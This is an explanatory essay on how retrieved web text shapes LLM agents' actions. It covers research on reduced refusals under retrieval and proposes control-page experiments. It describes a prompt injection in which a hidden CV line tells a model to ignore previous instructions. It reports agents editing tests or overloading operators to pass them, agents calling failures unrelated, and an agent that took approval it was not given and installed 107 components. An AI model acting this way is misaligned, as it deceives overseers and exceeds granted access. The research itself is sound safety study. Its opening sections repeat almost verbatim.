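# How retrieved web text changes what language-model agents do, not only what they believe

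## What a retrieved page can carry besides facts

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it reads, decides and acts. It can output a search query, a command for the computer to run or an edit to a file, and a surrounding program carries out that step and gives the model the result. People use agents to write software, answer research questions and operate websites. Much of what the agents read comes from the open web, where strangers wrote it for other purposes.

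Much of the research on the dangers of agents reading web pages concerns attackers who plant commands in the pages, or false information that an agent then repeats. Web pages also contain logs of people at work, instructions, descriptions of characters, opinions and complaints. Any of these might change what an agent does, even if nothing on the page is false and nobody meant any harm.

### From a search query to an action

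Suppose a user asks an agent to get a software project's build to pass. A build automatically turns source code into a working program and then runs the project's tests, each of which checks one piece of the program's behaviour. Three tests time out, and the model outputs a search query such as "integration tests time out after upgrade". The surrounding program sends the query to a search engine and pastes the text of the resulting pages into the context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next output. This step is called retrieval. The model might then output an edit to a settings file. The program makes the edit, reruns the tests and adds the test report to the context. The cycle repeats until the model declares the job finished.

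In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested search agents built on 17 models. Their default set-up gave the agent five pages per query, with up to 2,000 tokens of each. They also sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for queries typical of ordinary users, and 380 of them (4.3%) came from content farms and similarly dubious sites. An agent that searches often will therefore sometimes read poor text even if no attacker targets it.

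According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the system's instructions, the user's request and the output of every tool, including retrieved web pages, form one continuous sequence in the model's context. Only special markers show which part is which, and the model processes all of it in the same way.

A model's behaviour depends on that context and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the provider copies the weights onto many machines, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A running copy with its own context is called an instance. Ten thousand instances may run at once with identical weights, differing only in their contexts and in some randomness in the choice of tokens. A page that one instance reads doesn't affect the others, but another instance that reads the same page in a similar situation will probably react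 similarly. Researchers use the term in-context learning for changes in behaviour that come from text in the context while the weights stay the same.

### Five kinds of text and one failing build

A retrieved page might contain the claim that version 4 of the database library cut the default timeout from 30 seconds to 5. This changes what the agent does only if the agent believes it and it is relevant to a choice the agent faces. Here it is relevant, and the agent raises the timeout. Claims found by search do change what agents conclude. When Dong and colleagues asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search, its yes-or-no answer flipped in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unverified treatment after it had read anecdotes.

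The page might instead hold a demonstration, which is text that shows an agent or a person acting in a situation. Suppose a developer has posted a work log in which the same three tests time out. The developer investigates briefly, adds a skip marker to each test (an annotation that makes the test program pass over it) and then gets a successful build. The log contains no recommendation. It changes the agent's behavior only if the agent treats the developer's situation as its own and continues in the same way, which comes easily to a program built to continue patterns.

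A how-to guide lists the steps for a task, such as opening the test file, adding the skip marker and running the build again. The agent has to judge that the guide covers its problem, but it can then carry out the steps without having to consider whether they are wise. Code samples work in much the same way. Dong and colleagues cite a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had drawn from an unreliable GitHub page, because the code exposed his private key.

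A persona description is text about who or what an agent is and how such an agent behaves. On our page it might read: "You are a release engineer. Release engineers keep things moving, and a blocked build is their failure." The agent has to apply the description to itself and then work out what such a character would do about three failing tests, because the text never mentions skipping them. In experiments on ideas that spread between agents, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a more flamboyant example, which included the line "You are a Warden of the Iron Foundation" and a list of a Warden's duties. It was placed in one agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, where an agent is far more likely to adopt it than on a web page.

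Last, the page might be a forum thread where people complain that the test suite is noise, that whoever wrote it has never shipped anything, and that life is short. For this to matter, the agent has to adopt their attitude and give failing tests less weight than it otherwise would. The effect would only show later, when the agent chooses between a long investigation and a shortcut.

Real pages mix these freely, and a single blog post can contain all five. They are worth distinguishing because each depends on the reader in a different way, so an agent might resist one and yield to another.

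### A guide with no false sentence in it

Here is a short guide of the kind the agent might find:

> A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Flaky tests hold up builds in many projects. In pytest, a test framework for Python, you can mark a test with "skip" so that it does not count as a failure. Add the marker to each failing test and run the build again.

The guide's four statements are true and its final instruction does what the reader would expect, so a fact-checker would pass every line. But the guide has no step for finding out why the tests fail. If the timeouts come from a real bug, such as a database query that never returns, an agent that follows the guide ships the bug, and the user sees a successful build and assumes the software works.

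The advice to ignore failing tests is sometimes right, which makes it harder to dismiss. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports that Google's FlowAgent, which proposes fixes for failing tests, ignores known flaky tests and tests that were already failing in the repository. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), the prompt for an agent that only installs software says that failing tests "are not your problem", because the researchers had deliberately copied in tests from a later version of the code. Ignoring failures is a bad habit when an agent assumes they don't matter, but in both of these cases someone had established that beforehand.

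Agents can cheat on tests or dismiss failing ones without a guide that advises it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass the tests only by breaking the specification. Agents cheated in ways that ranged from simple edits to the tests to overloading operators, which means redefining what a comparison such as "equals" does. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software stage by stage, agents ended 367 stages with some of their own tests still failing. In 321 of those (87.5%), the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. Some of those statements may well have been correct, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with failing tests still passed the benchmark's hidden tests. So when an agent reads the guide and then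 skips the tests, the guide may have contributed nothing. To measure the guide's effect, researchers would need to compare it with a control page of the same topic and length that lacks the advice.

Newer models look much better under open pressure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) used a scripted colleague to push each model repeatedly to take an unsafe shortcut. The five flagship models tested from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 93% and 98% on resisting. The same five did worse when they took over work in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record, with a pass rate of 81%, compared with 97% in the ordinary version of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93% on resisting pressure and 64% on taking over. The models failed by not repairing or not reporting the earlier cheating, which is different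 from copying it. A calm technical guide exerts no pressure, so I would not expect the high scores on resisting pressure to be much help in predicting how models respond to one.

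## What a retrieved page can carry besides facts

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next given all the text so far, adds that token and repeats. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it reads, decides and acts. Its output can be a search query, a command-line instruction or a file edit, which a surrounding program carries out before feeding the result back to the model. People use agents to write software, answer research questions and operate websites. Much of what agents read comes from the open web, where strangers wrote it for other purposes.

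Much of the research on the dangers of retrieved web text concerns commands that attackers plant in pages, or false information that an agent then repeats. Pages also contain logs of people at work, instructions, descriptions of characters, opinions and complaints. Any of these might change what an agent does, even if nothing on the page is false and nobody meant any harm.

### From a search query to an action

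A user might ask an agent to get a software project's build to pass. The build is the automatic process that turns source code into a working program and then tests it. If three tests time out, the model might output a search query such as "integration tests time out after upgrade". The surrounding program sends the query to a search engine and adds the text of the resulting pages to the context, which is the text the model is given to produce its next output. This step is called retrieval. The model might then output an edit to a settings file. The program makes the edit, reruns the tests and adds the test report to the context. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished.

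Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSearch*, tested search agents built on 17 models. Their default set-up gave an agent five pages per query, with up to 2,000 tokens from each. They also sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for queries typical of ordinary users, and 380 of them (4.3%) came from content farms and similarly dubious sites. An agent that searches often will therefore sometimes read low-quality text even when no attacker targets it.

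*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the system's instructions, the user's request and the output of every tool, including retrieved web pages, form one continuous sequence in the model's context. Only special markers distinguish the parts, and the model processes all of them in the same way.

A model's behaviour depends on that context and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the provider copies the weights onto many machines, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Each running copy with its own context is called an instance. Ten thousand instances of a model may run at once with identical weights, differing only in their contexts and in some randomness in the choice of tokens. When one instance reads a page, it doesn't affect the others, but another instance that reads the same page in a similar situation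 will probably react in a similar way. Researchers use the term in-context learning for a change in behaviour that comes from text in the context, without any change to the weights.

### Five kinds of text and one failing build

A retrieved page might contain the claim that version 4 of the database library cut the default timeout from 30 seconds to 5. This changes what the agent does only if the agent believes it and it bears on a choice the agent is making. Here it does, so the agent raises the timeout. Claims found by search do change what agents conclude. Dong and colleagues put 1,000 health questions to an agent with and without search, and its yes-or-no answer flipped in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unverified treatment after it had read anecdotes.

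The page might instead hold a demonstration, meaning text that shows an agent or a person acting in a situation. For example, a developer might have posted a work log in which they hit the same three test timeouts as the agent, investigate a little, mark all three tests to be skipped, and then get a successful build. The log contains no advice, so it changes the agent's conduct only if the agent treats the developer's situation as its own and continues in the same way, which comes easily to a program built to continue patterns.

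A how-to guide lists the steps for a task, such as opening the test file, adding the skip marker and running the build again. Once an agent judges that the guide covers its problem, it can carry out the steps without considering whether they are wise. Code samples work in much the same way. Dong and colleagues cite a developer who used code that ChatGPT had drawn from an unreliable GitHub page. He exposed his private key and lost about $2,500.

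A persona description says who or what an agent is and how such an agent behaves. In the build case it might read, "You are a release engineer. Release engineers keep things moving, and a blocked build is their failure." This text never mentions skipping tests, so the agent has to apply the description to itself and work out what such a character would do about three failing tests. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a more flamboyant description in *Mind Viruses*, in experiments on ideas that spread between agents. It included the line "You are a Warden of the Iron Foundation" and went on to describe a Warden's duties. They placed it in one agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, where it is presumably more likely to affect the agent than on a web page.

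Last, the page might be a forum thread where people complain that the test suite is noise and that whoever wrote it has never shipped anything. This matters only if the agent adopts their attitude and gives failing tests less weight than it otherwise would. The effect would only show later, when the agent chooses between a long investigation and a shortcut.

Real pages mix these, and a single blog post can contain all five. They are worth distinguishing because each requires something different from the reader, so an agent might resist one and yield to another.

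### A guide with no false sentence in it

Here is a short guide of the kind the agent might find:

> A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. Flaky tests hold up builds in many projects. In pytest, a Python test framework, you can mark a test with "skip" so that it does not count as a failure. Add the marker to each failing test and run the build again.

The guide's four statements are true and its final instruction has the effect the reader would expect, so a fact-checker would pass every line. But the guide has no step for finding out why the tests fail. If the timeouts come from a real bug, such as a database query that never returns, an agent that follows the guide ships the bug, and the user sees a successful build and assumes the software works.

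Advice to ignore failing tests is harder to dismiss because it is sometimes right. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes Google's FlowAgent, which proposes fixes for failing tests but ignores known flaky tests and tests that were already failing in the repository. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), the prompt for an agent that only installs software includes a notice that failing tests are expected, because some of the tests came from a later version of the code. Ignoring failures is a bad habit when an agent just assumes they don't matter, but in both of these cases somebody had established that beforehand.

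Agents can cheat on tests or dismiss failing ones without a guide that advises it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) includes coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. It recorded cheating that ranged from simple edits of the tests to operator overloading, which redefines what an operation such as "equals" does. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software stage by stage, agents ended 367 stages with their own tests still failing. In 321 of those (87.5%), the agent stated that the failure was unrelated or had been there before. Some of those statements may well have been correct, since 45.2% of the stages that ended this way still passed the benchmark's hidden tests. So when an agent reads the guide and then skips the tests, the guide may have contributed nothing.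 Finding out requires a comparison with a control page of the same topic and length but without the advice.

Newer models resist open pressure well. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a scripted colleague repeatedly pressed each model to take an unsafe shortcut, and five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 93% and 98% on resisting. Their pass rate fell from 97% to 81% when they took over work in which a weaker model had already cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93% on resisting pressure and only 64% on taking over. Failing to repair or report another model's cheating is different from copying it, so this is indirect evidence at best. Still, a calm technical guide applies no pressure, so the high scores on resisting pressure may not carry over to it.

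### The correction test

A false belief also changes actions. The agent that wrongly believes version 4 changed the timeout edits a settings file it should have left alone. So a changed action alone does not show that a page passed on anything beyond a fact. A better test is to correct the belief and watch what the agent does next. Once it learns that version 4 did not change the timeout, it has no reason for the edit and should reverse it.

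The skipping guide contains no false sentence to correct. The agent may have wrongly inferred from it that these three tests are flaky, and correcting that inference might lead the agent to restore them. But suppose the agent learns that the tests had caught a real bug, moves on to an unrelated project with a failing build, and uses the skip marker again. Then it has picked up a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across tasks, which a false belief about the first project can't explain.

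It is hard to separate the beliefs an agent picks up from a page from the habits it picks up, because guides and forum threads carry unstated claims ("this is how people normally do it") that a correction can address. Telling the agent that skipping tests is bad practice doesn't help distinguish them, because that amounts to a new instruction, which the agent might obey whatever it had picked up before. Models also don't always act on what they can recognise. When Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to filter out unreliable pages, it caught 44.2% of them, which cut the rate of unsafe answers by roughly half. Just reminding the agent in its prompt that pages might be unreliable did little. An agent that keeps behaving the same way after a correction may therefore have acquired a habit, or it may just be bad at acting on what it knows.

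### Influence without an attacker's command

Prompt injection is the best-studied way for a page to change an agent's conduct. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve it for interview, and the model does so. David C attributes this weakness to the fact that models have no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only ever predict the next token. In the build case, an injection might be a line of invisible text telling the agent to send the project's passwords to some address.

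Prompt injection has two defining features. An attacker wrote the text for the agent, and the text contains a command the user never asked for. The skipping guide has neither feature, though it is written in the imperative, as guides are. Because injections and ordinary guides both give instructions, they can be hard to tell apart in practice. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) examines malicious instructions placed in README files, the documentation an agent is supposed to follow when it sets up a software project. A planted step can have the same grammar as a legitimate one, so the agent has to judge whose purpose each step serves.

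Attackers have also moved towards ordinary persuasion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack, a polite email about restructuring materials that worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI says such a message is as hard to spot as a lie. An attacker could use any of the five kinds of text without including a command.

An agent that resists injection can still be misled by other content in the pages it retrieves. In 2025 tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini in a "deep research" set-up gave the unsafe result in 9.4% of injection cases and 77.2% of misinformation cases. None of the injections worked on GPT-5 with search tools, but other pages still misled it.

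*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case with no attacker. A laboratory's main agent recommended installing a developer tool, a second agent objected, and the main agent acknowledged an order to stand down. Six hours later, a university researcher forwarded the main agent a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The agent then presented the tool as the answer to a problem in the laboratory's systems. The researcher replied "continué", meaning that it should keep talking, but the agent took this as approval. Within about twelve minutes, it installed 107 components, overwrote a registry and attempted a command that needs administrator rights. The thread included installation commands, but they were for human developers to copy and paste, and nobody had asked the agent to run them.

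Cuadros and Maiga suggest that when text presents a tool as a new ability for its reader, the question shifts from "is this true?" to "should I adopt this?", and fact-checking answers only the first. They are rightly cautious about the cause. The agent already favoured the tool, had unrestricted access to the command line, and had conflicting guidelines ("ask first" and "be resourceful before asking"), so a single incident cannot show that the thread made the difference.

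### Reading and training

A web page can also reach a model through training, if the developer includes it in the training data. Training changes the weights, so every instance starts with whatever the model picked up from the page. Reading a page affects only the instance that reads it, immediately and for as long as the text stays in its context. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* draws the same distinction for attacks, since data poisoning happens during training and prompt injection happens while the model runs.

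Reading is also the only way for an existing model to take in something published after its training data ends. Dong and colleagues built this into their tests by dating the misleading pages after the models' cutoff. A guide published this morning can affect a build this afternoon without any new training. The guide's influence ordinarily ends with the context. An instance that starts on the same project tomorrow will see the advice only if it finds the page again or loads a file in which an earlier instance saved it.

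## Separating what a page transmits from what retrieval does by itself

Suppose the agent with the failing build reads the developer's work log, in which somebody skips three tests, and then skips its own three. The log may have contributed nothing, since agents also dismiss failing tests unprompted. Even if reading it did matter, another page about test timeouts might have had the same effect, because searching changes a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with the page's content. By the time the model decides about the tests, its context contains instructions for using the search tool and a few thousand extra words about timeouts, and it has already taken a step towards finishing the job. Any of these could make it more likely to take a shortcut.

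Transmission means that reading a page moves an agent's behaviour towards what the page shows, prescribes or describes. To establish it, researchers have to know how much of the change any page would have caused. The best measurements of that come from research on a related question, whether models refuse harmful requests. Models refuse most such requests when they have nothing to read, so a drop in refusals is easy to see.

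### Refusals before and after a model can search

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered without a search tool, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and then as an agent that could search the open web. The researchers built the web agent twice, using the software frameworks Agno and AutoGen, and had a separate language model grade the answers. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts.

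| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web (Agno) | Open web (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Every model refused less often with retrieval, and Qwen's refusal rate fell furthest, from 96% to 55%. But Qwen refused 82% of the prompts under the other framework, so the surrounding software alone made a difference of 27 points. On this benchmark, the large drop in refusals came between no retrieval and Wikipedia. Moving from Wikipedia to the open web raised refusals about as often as it lowered them, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining consistently as access widens.

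They then varied how much the LLaMA agent read and how well it searched. A single query that returned one document lowered refusals on all four benchmarks, and four rounds of searching with ten documents each lowered them only a little further. A better search procedure raised the share of needed documents found in the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%, but the agent's safety scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. On 250 harmless prompts, the model scored 4.39 out of 5 for safety without retrieval and 4.45 with it, a difference well within chance. These results all come from one 3-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

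A fall in refusals is harder to interpret on the two benchmarks about social stereotypes. The researchers had shortened the questions to ones such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and an agent that looks up the figures and reports them isn't obviously misbehaving.

Larger models did better. Gemma with 27 billion parameters refused every XSTest prompt without retrieval and 94% with Wikipedia. On SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, its refusal rate still fell from 91% to 70% with retrieval. Safety reminders in the agent's instructions also recovered some of the loss, for example from 0.68 to 0.84 for Qwen with Wikipedia.

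Yu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Retrieved text may shift the model from judging a request to summarising information about it, or the agent's instructions to search and answer may override its safety instructions. Their experiment can't distinguish between them, because an agent gets the page and the tool instructions together.

### The same page, delivered three ways

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated the effect of a page's content from the effect of retrieval itself by keeping the page the same and changing how it reached the model. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing test set covering areas such as cybercrime and misinformation, and collected up to five real, on-topic web pages for each, 1,405 in all. The pages for each request ranged from one that opposes it, such as a safety warning or a counter-argument,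 to one that supplies what it asks for. Nobody altered the pages or planted anything in them.

Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then received the requests. GPT-4o graded each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and its grades agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 400. There were four conditions:

- With no page, the model received only the request. Mean harmfulness was 1.80.
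- With fetching and answering in one step, the message gave a web address and asked the model to open it and carry out the request from its content. The mean was 2.66.
- With the text pasted in, the model got the same page inside the message and used no tool. The mean was 2.47.
- With fetching first and the request later, the model opened the page in reply to a harmless message, and the harmful request followed in the next one. The mean was 2.44.

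The share of responses that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% in the one-step condition. The mean rose by 0.86 points, and 0.67 of that appeared when the researchers just pasted the text in, so most of the increase came from the text being present and the tool added a little more.

Nawal and colleagues call the gap between 2.66 and 2.44 a commitment bias. Once a model has fetched a page for a harmful request, it has begun to carry the request out and is less likely to refuse. The gap could also arise because a second message gives the model another chance to refuse. To test this, they put a bland greeting before the one-step request for six of the models. The greeting cut harmfulness by 0.10, about a third of the reduction from fetching first for the same requests.

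They summarise the increase as a sum of three terms:

ΔH = α + βB + γs

ΔH is the rise in mean harmfulness over the no-page condition. B is 1 if the model fetches and answers in one step and 0 if it doesn't. The stance of the page, s, runs from 0 for a page that opposes the request to 1 for a page that supplies what it asks for. The coupling term β is 0.22, the one-step average minus the fetch-first average. The stance term γ is 0.66, because one-step responses averaged 2.91 with the most helpful pages and 2.25 with the opposing ones. α is the rise that relevance alone produces, with an opposing page and no coupling. The paper doesn't report α, but its averages imply roughly 0.23. One-step responses to opposing pages scored 0.45 above the baseline, and coupling accounts for 0.22 of that, assuming it has the same effect with opposing pages as with the others.

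This is a way of accounting for the effects more than a theory, and a straight line fits the effect of stance poorly. From the most opposed pages to the most helpful, the averages are 2.25, 2.73, 2.71, 2.71 and 2.91. Nearly three quarters of the whole stance effect comes from the step between pages that oppose the request and pages that discuss the subject without supplying anything. Each stance is also represented by different pages, so differences in length or authority may explain part of the gap, as Nawal and colleagues acknowledge.

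### Pages that argue against the request

Oddly, even the opposing pages raised mean harmfulness, from 1.80 to 2.25 (25%), compared with giving the model nothing to read. In one case, a model with no page refused to write an encyclopaedia passage asserting a wartime propaganda claim. Given a fact-check that debunked the claim, the same model wrote the passage and added citations that were not on the page.

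The models moved away from the page's position. If they had copied the attitude of what they read, a page full of warnings should have pushed harmfulness below 1.80. A researcher who only compared reading a page with reading nothing would see a large change in conduct and could easily attribute it to the page's influence. That would be true in a sense, but the models had not adopted anything the page recommended.

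The harmful material seems to have come from the models themselves. Nawal and colleagues examined cases where an opposing page had made two Qwen models more harmful. On the same harmfulness scale, the pages averaged about 2 and the responses just over 4, and around nine tenths of the three-word sequences in the responses appeared nowhere on the page. The researchers also removed each model's tendency to refuse and had it write about the same subjects without a page. Most of the original responses were closer in vocabulary to this writing than to the page, though this comparison rests on 14 cases for one model and 11 for the other. They conclude that a page on the right topic prompts the model to use its own knowledge of that topic and weakens its refusal, whatever the page recommends.

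This explanation predicts that a page on the wrong topic should have little effect, as the researchers found. When they swapped in pages from unrelated harmful requests, the one-step average dropped from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 for no page. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probability that a response would open with a refusal was 0.83 with no page, 0.18 with an opposing page and 0.77 with an unrelated page of the same length. Replacing the sensitive terms in the opposing page with neutral words, while keeping its warnings, raised the probability to 0.65. The researchers chose the 50 requests for this test because the effect had already appeared in them, so these figures overstate its typical size.

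The rise with opposing pages was also much weaker in some models than in others. It was statistically reliable in five of the eight open models, and Gemma's average fell slightly. In six commercial models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.61 points, excluding copyright requests, for which opposing pages usually made models refuse more. Models that refuse nearly everything may show almost no rise. But safety training gives a model little reason to refuse ordinary shortcuts, such as skipping a test, so the strength of refusals in newer models is a poor guide to how retrieval affects those shortcuts.

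### Fetching first, and training search agents

Having the model fetch the page before it sees the request removed about a quarter of the total rise in harmfulness (0.22 of 0.86 points), and it did not make the models less useful. On 94 trivia questions per model, seven models averaged 85.0% correct when they fetched first and 68.5% when they fetched and answered together. Still, all eight models remained more harmful than with no page. The method also requires knowing which page to fetch before the request arrives. That suits an assistant working from a chosen document, but an agent that writes its own search queries needs to see the request first.

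Giving six of the models a 400-word summary instead of the page removed about a third of the increase, and giving them only the most relevant passages removed almost none. Both methods keep the text on topic, so the result fits the relevance explanation.

In *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. (Dong and colleagues' *SafeSearch* is a separate work.) The training data mixed 79,168 ordinary questions, which earned a reward for correct answers, with 12,204 harmful instructions, which earned a reward for responses that were safe and still somewhat helpful. Each search query also received its own reward, with a penalty for unsafe queries.

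On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time without search and 27.3% of the time as a search agent. Training it only to answer questions well raised the search agent's rate to 36.3%, while the mixed training lowered it to 0.2%. Both kinds of training gave 54.9% accuracy on a trivia benchmark. The smaller model improved less, and still answered harmfully on 48.9% of prompts that disguise their purpose, down from 88.6%.

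Part of this gain probably comes from reading less. After the mixed training, the larger model searched on 4.9% of the StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 68.6% after training for accuracy alone. Filtering did little. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the harmful rate only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents only to 35.2%. If the harmful text comes mainly from the model, filtering the pages can't reduce it much. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) likewise restored safe searching with a penalty during training, without a loss of accuracy.

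Zhan and colleagues used small models and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is much tamer than the open web. Their experiments also measured refusal. An agent that has learned not to search for dangerous information may still copy a developer who skips software tests, because nobody has asked it for anything dangerous.

### The transmission effect

The transmission effect is what remains after subtracting the result for a matched control page, which has the same topic and length but lacks the behaviour:

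transmission effect = rate of the behaviour with the page − rate with the matched control page

The control's rate minus the rate with no page gives the part that comes from retrieval.

In an invented example, researchers run the build task many times and count how often the agent skips the failing tests without investigating. It does so in 4% of runs with no page, 10% with a control page that describes the same timeouts but shows nobody skipping tests, and 25% with the developer's log. The log raises the rate by 21 points over no page, but 6 of those points come from retrieval and 15 from the log's content.

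With 100 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 10 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. The 6-point difference for retrieval would have a margin of about 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. With 1,000 runs per condition, the margins shrink to about 3 and 2 points.

The same subtraction works roughly on Nawal and colleagues' averages. The mean was 1.80 with no page, 2.73 with pages that discuss the subject without supplying anything, and 2.91 with pages that supply everything. If the pages that only discuss the subject are the control, retrieving something relevant accounts for 0.93 points and the instructions themselves for only 0.18. If the opposing pages are the control, the instructions account for 0.66, so the choice of control can more than triple the apparent effect of a page's content.

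### What the control has to match

The evidence so far suggests that a page's topic matters most. With an unrelated control, such as a page about gardening, the agent would behave roughly as it does with no page. Researchers would then attribute to the developer's log every effect that any page about test timeouts would have had.

The length of the added text can also change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, ranging from random tokens to novels and Wikipedia articles. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but to about half its starting level according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate throughout. Newer models can be sensitive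 to length too. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku never refused to answer questions with a false premise at 2,000 tokens, but refused 89.6% of them at 128,000. A few web pages add perhaps 10,000 tokens, so the effect of one page's length may be small, but an agent that has worked for hours can have a very long context. Because length raises refusal rates in some models and lowers them in others, no single correction works for all of them, and the control has to be about as long as the page.

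The control should also reach the agent through the same tool call and at the same point in the task. Nawal and colleagues got different results from identical text depending on when the model fetched it. In the padding experiments, text placed after the task description hurt performance more than text placed before it.

The hardest decision is what to put in place of the behaviour. A control log that shows the developer patiently tracking down the bug is also a demonstration, and it may lower the skipping rate below what a neutral page would give. The difference between the two logs would then include both the increase in skipping caused by the original log and the decrease caused by the control. A fairer control might describe the same timeouts, stop before the developer responds to them, and make up the length with technical detail. Several control pages are better than one, since any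 single page may have a quirk that affects the agent.

### Carry-over and persistence

A positive transmission effect on the build task doesn't show what the agent picked up. It may have learned a specific response to test timeouts or a general tendency to silence warnings. To find out which, researchers can keep the text in the context and give the agent a second task that the page was not about. For instance, the agent might import a customer list and find that a validation check rejects 40 of the rows. It can investigate those rows or switch the check off. If agents that read the log switch the check off more often than agents that read the control page, the behavior has carried over to the new task.

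The comparison with the control page matters just as much here, because a long first task might make any agent more careless. It also helps to randomise whether the agent skips tests in the first task. Otherwise, the agent may copy its own earlier shortcut, which is still in its context, and the web page may have contributed only indirectly. Researchers can address this by giving some agents the page and the import job with no build task in between.

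A page's influence can persist through unrelated questions in the same context. Nawal and colleagues put one or two such questions between the page fetch and the harmful request. The first lowered mean harmfulness by 0.11 and the second by only another 0.02.

To test for persistence, researchers start a fresh instance with an empty context and give it a similar task. If they also restore the files to their original state, the effect has to disappear. A rate still above the control's would point to a mistake in the experiment, such as a memory feature left on. The more interesting version clears the context but keeps the changed files. The earlier instance may have saved a note such as "skip flaky integration tests", and its skip markers are still in the code, where a new instance will read them as the project's convention. By deleting only the note in some runs and only the markers in others,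 researchers can find out which one causes the new instance to skip tests.

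## Demonstrations: copying conduct shown in retrieved text

The developer's work log in the build example gives no advice, so it can influence an agent only by example. Language models respond strongly to examples. Given ten nouns with their plurals and then an eleventh noun, a model will usually output the plural without being told the task. Researchers have offered several partial explanations, which lead to different predictions about how far a habit shown on a web page should spread.

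### Copying tokens and recognising tasks

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers that contain attention heads. Each head compares the current token with the earlier tokens in the context, gives each earlier token a weight, and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's vector. This is how text on a retrieved page can affect the model's next token.

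Some attention heads copy text that appeared earlier in the context. Suppose a log contains "timed out, skip", and the agent's own output later reaches "timed out". The head finds the earlier "out", attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token, the comma, more likely to come next. The same step then makes "skip" more likely after the comma. Elhage and colleagues identified these induction heads in 2021, in models with two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that they also play a major role in in-context learning more broadly, even where wording doesn't repeat, in both small and large models.

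*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) described a more abstract mechanism. When a model reads examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, certain attention heads produce a compact vector that represents the task. Adding that vector to the model's computation on a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. In GPT-J, the most influential heads attended to the answers in the examples, and some were not induction heads.

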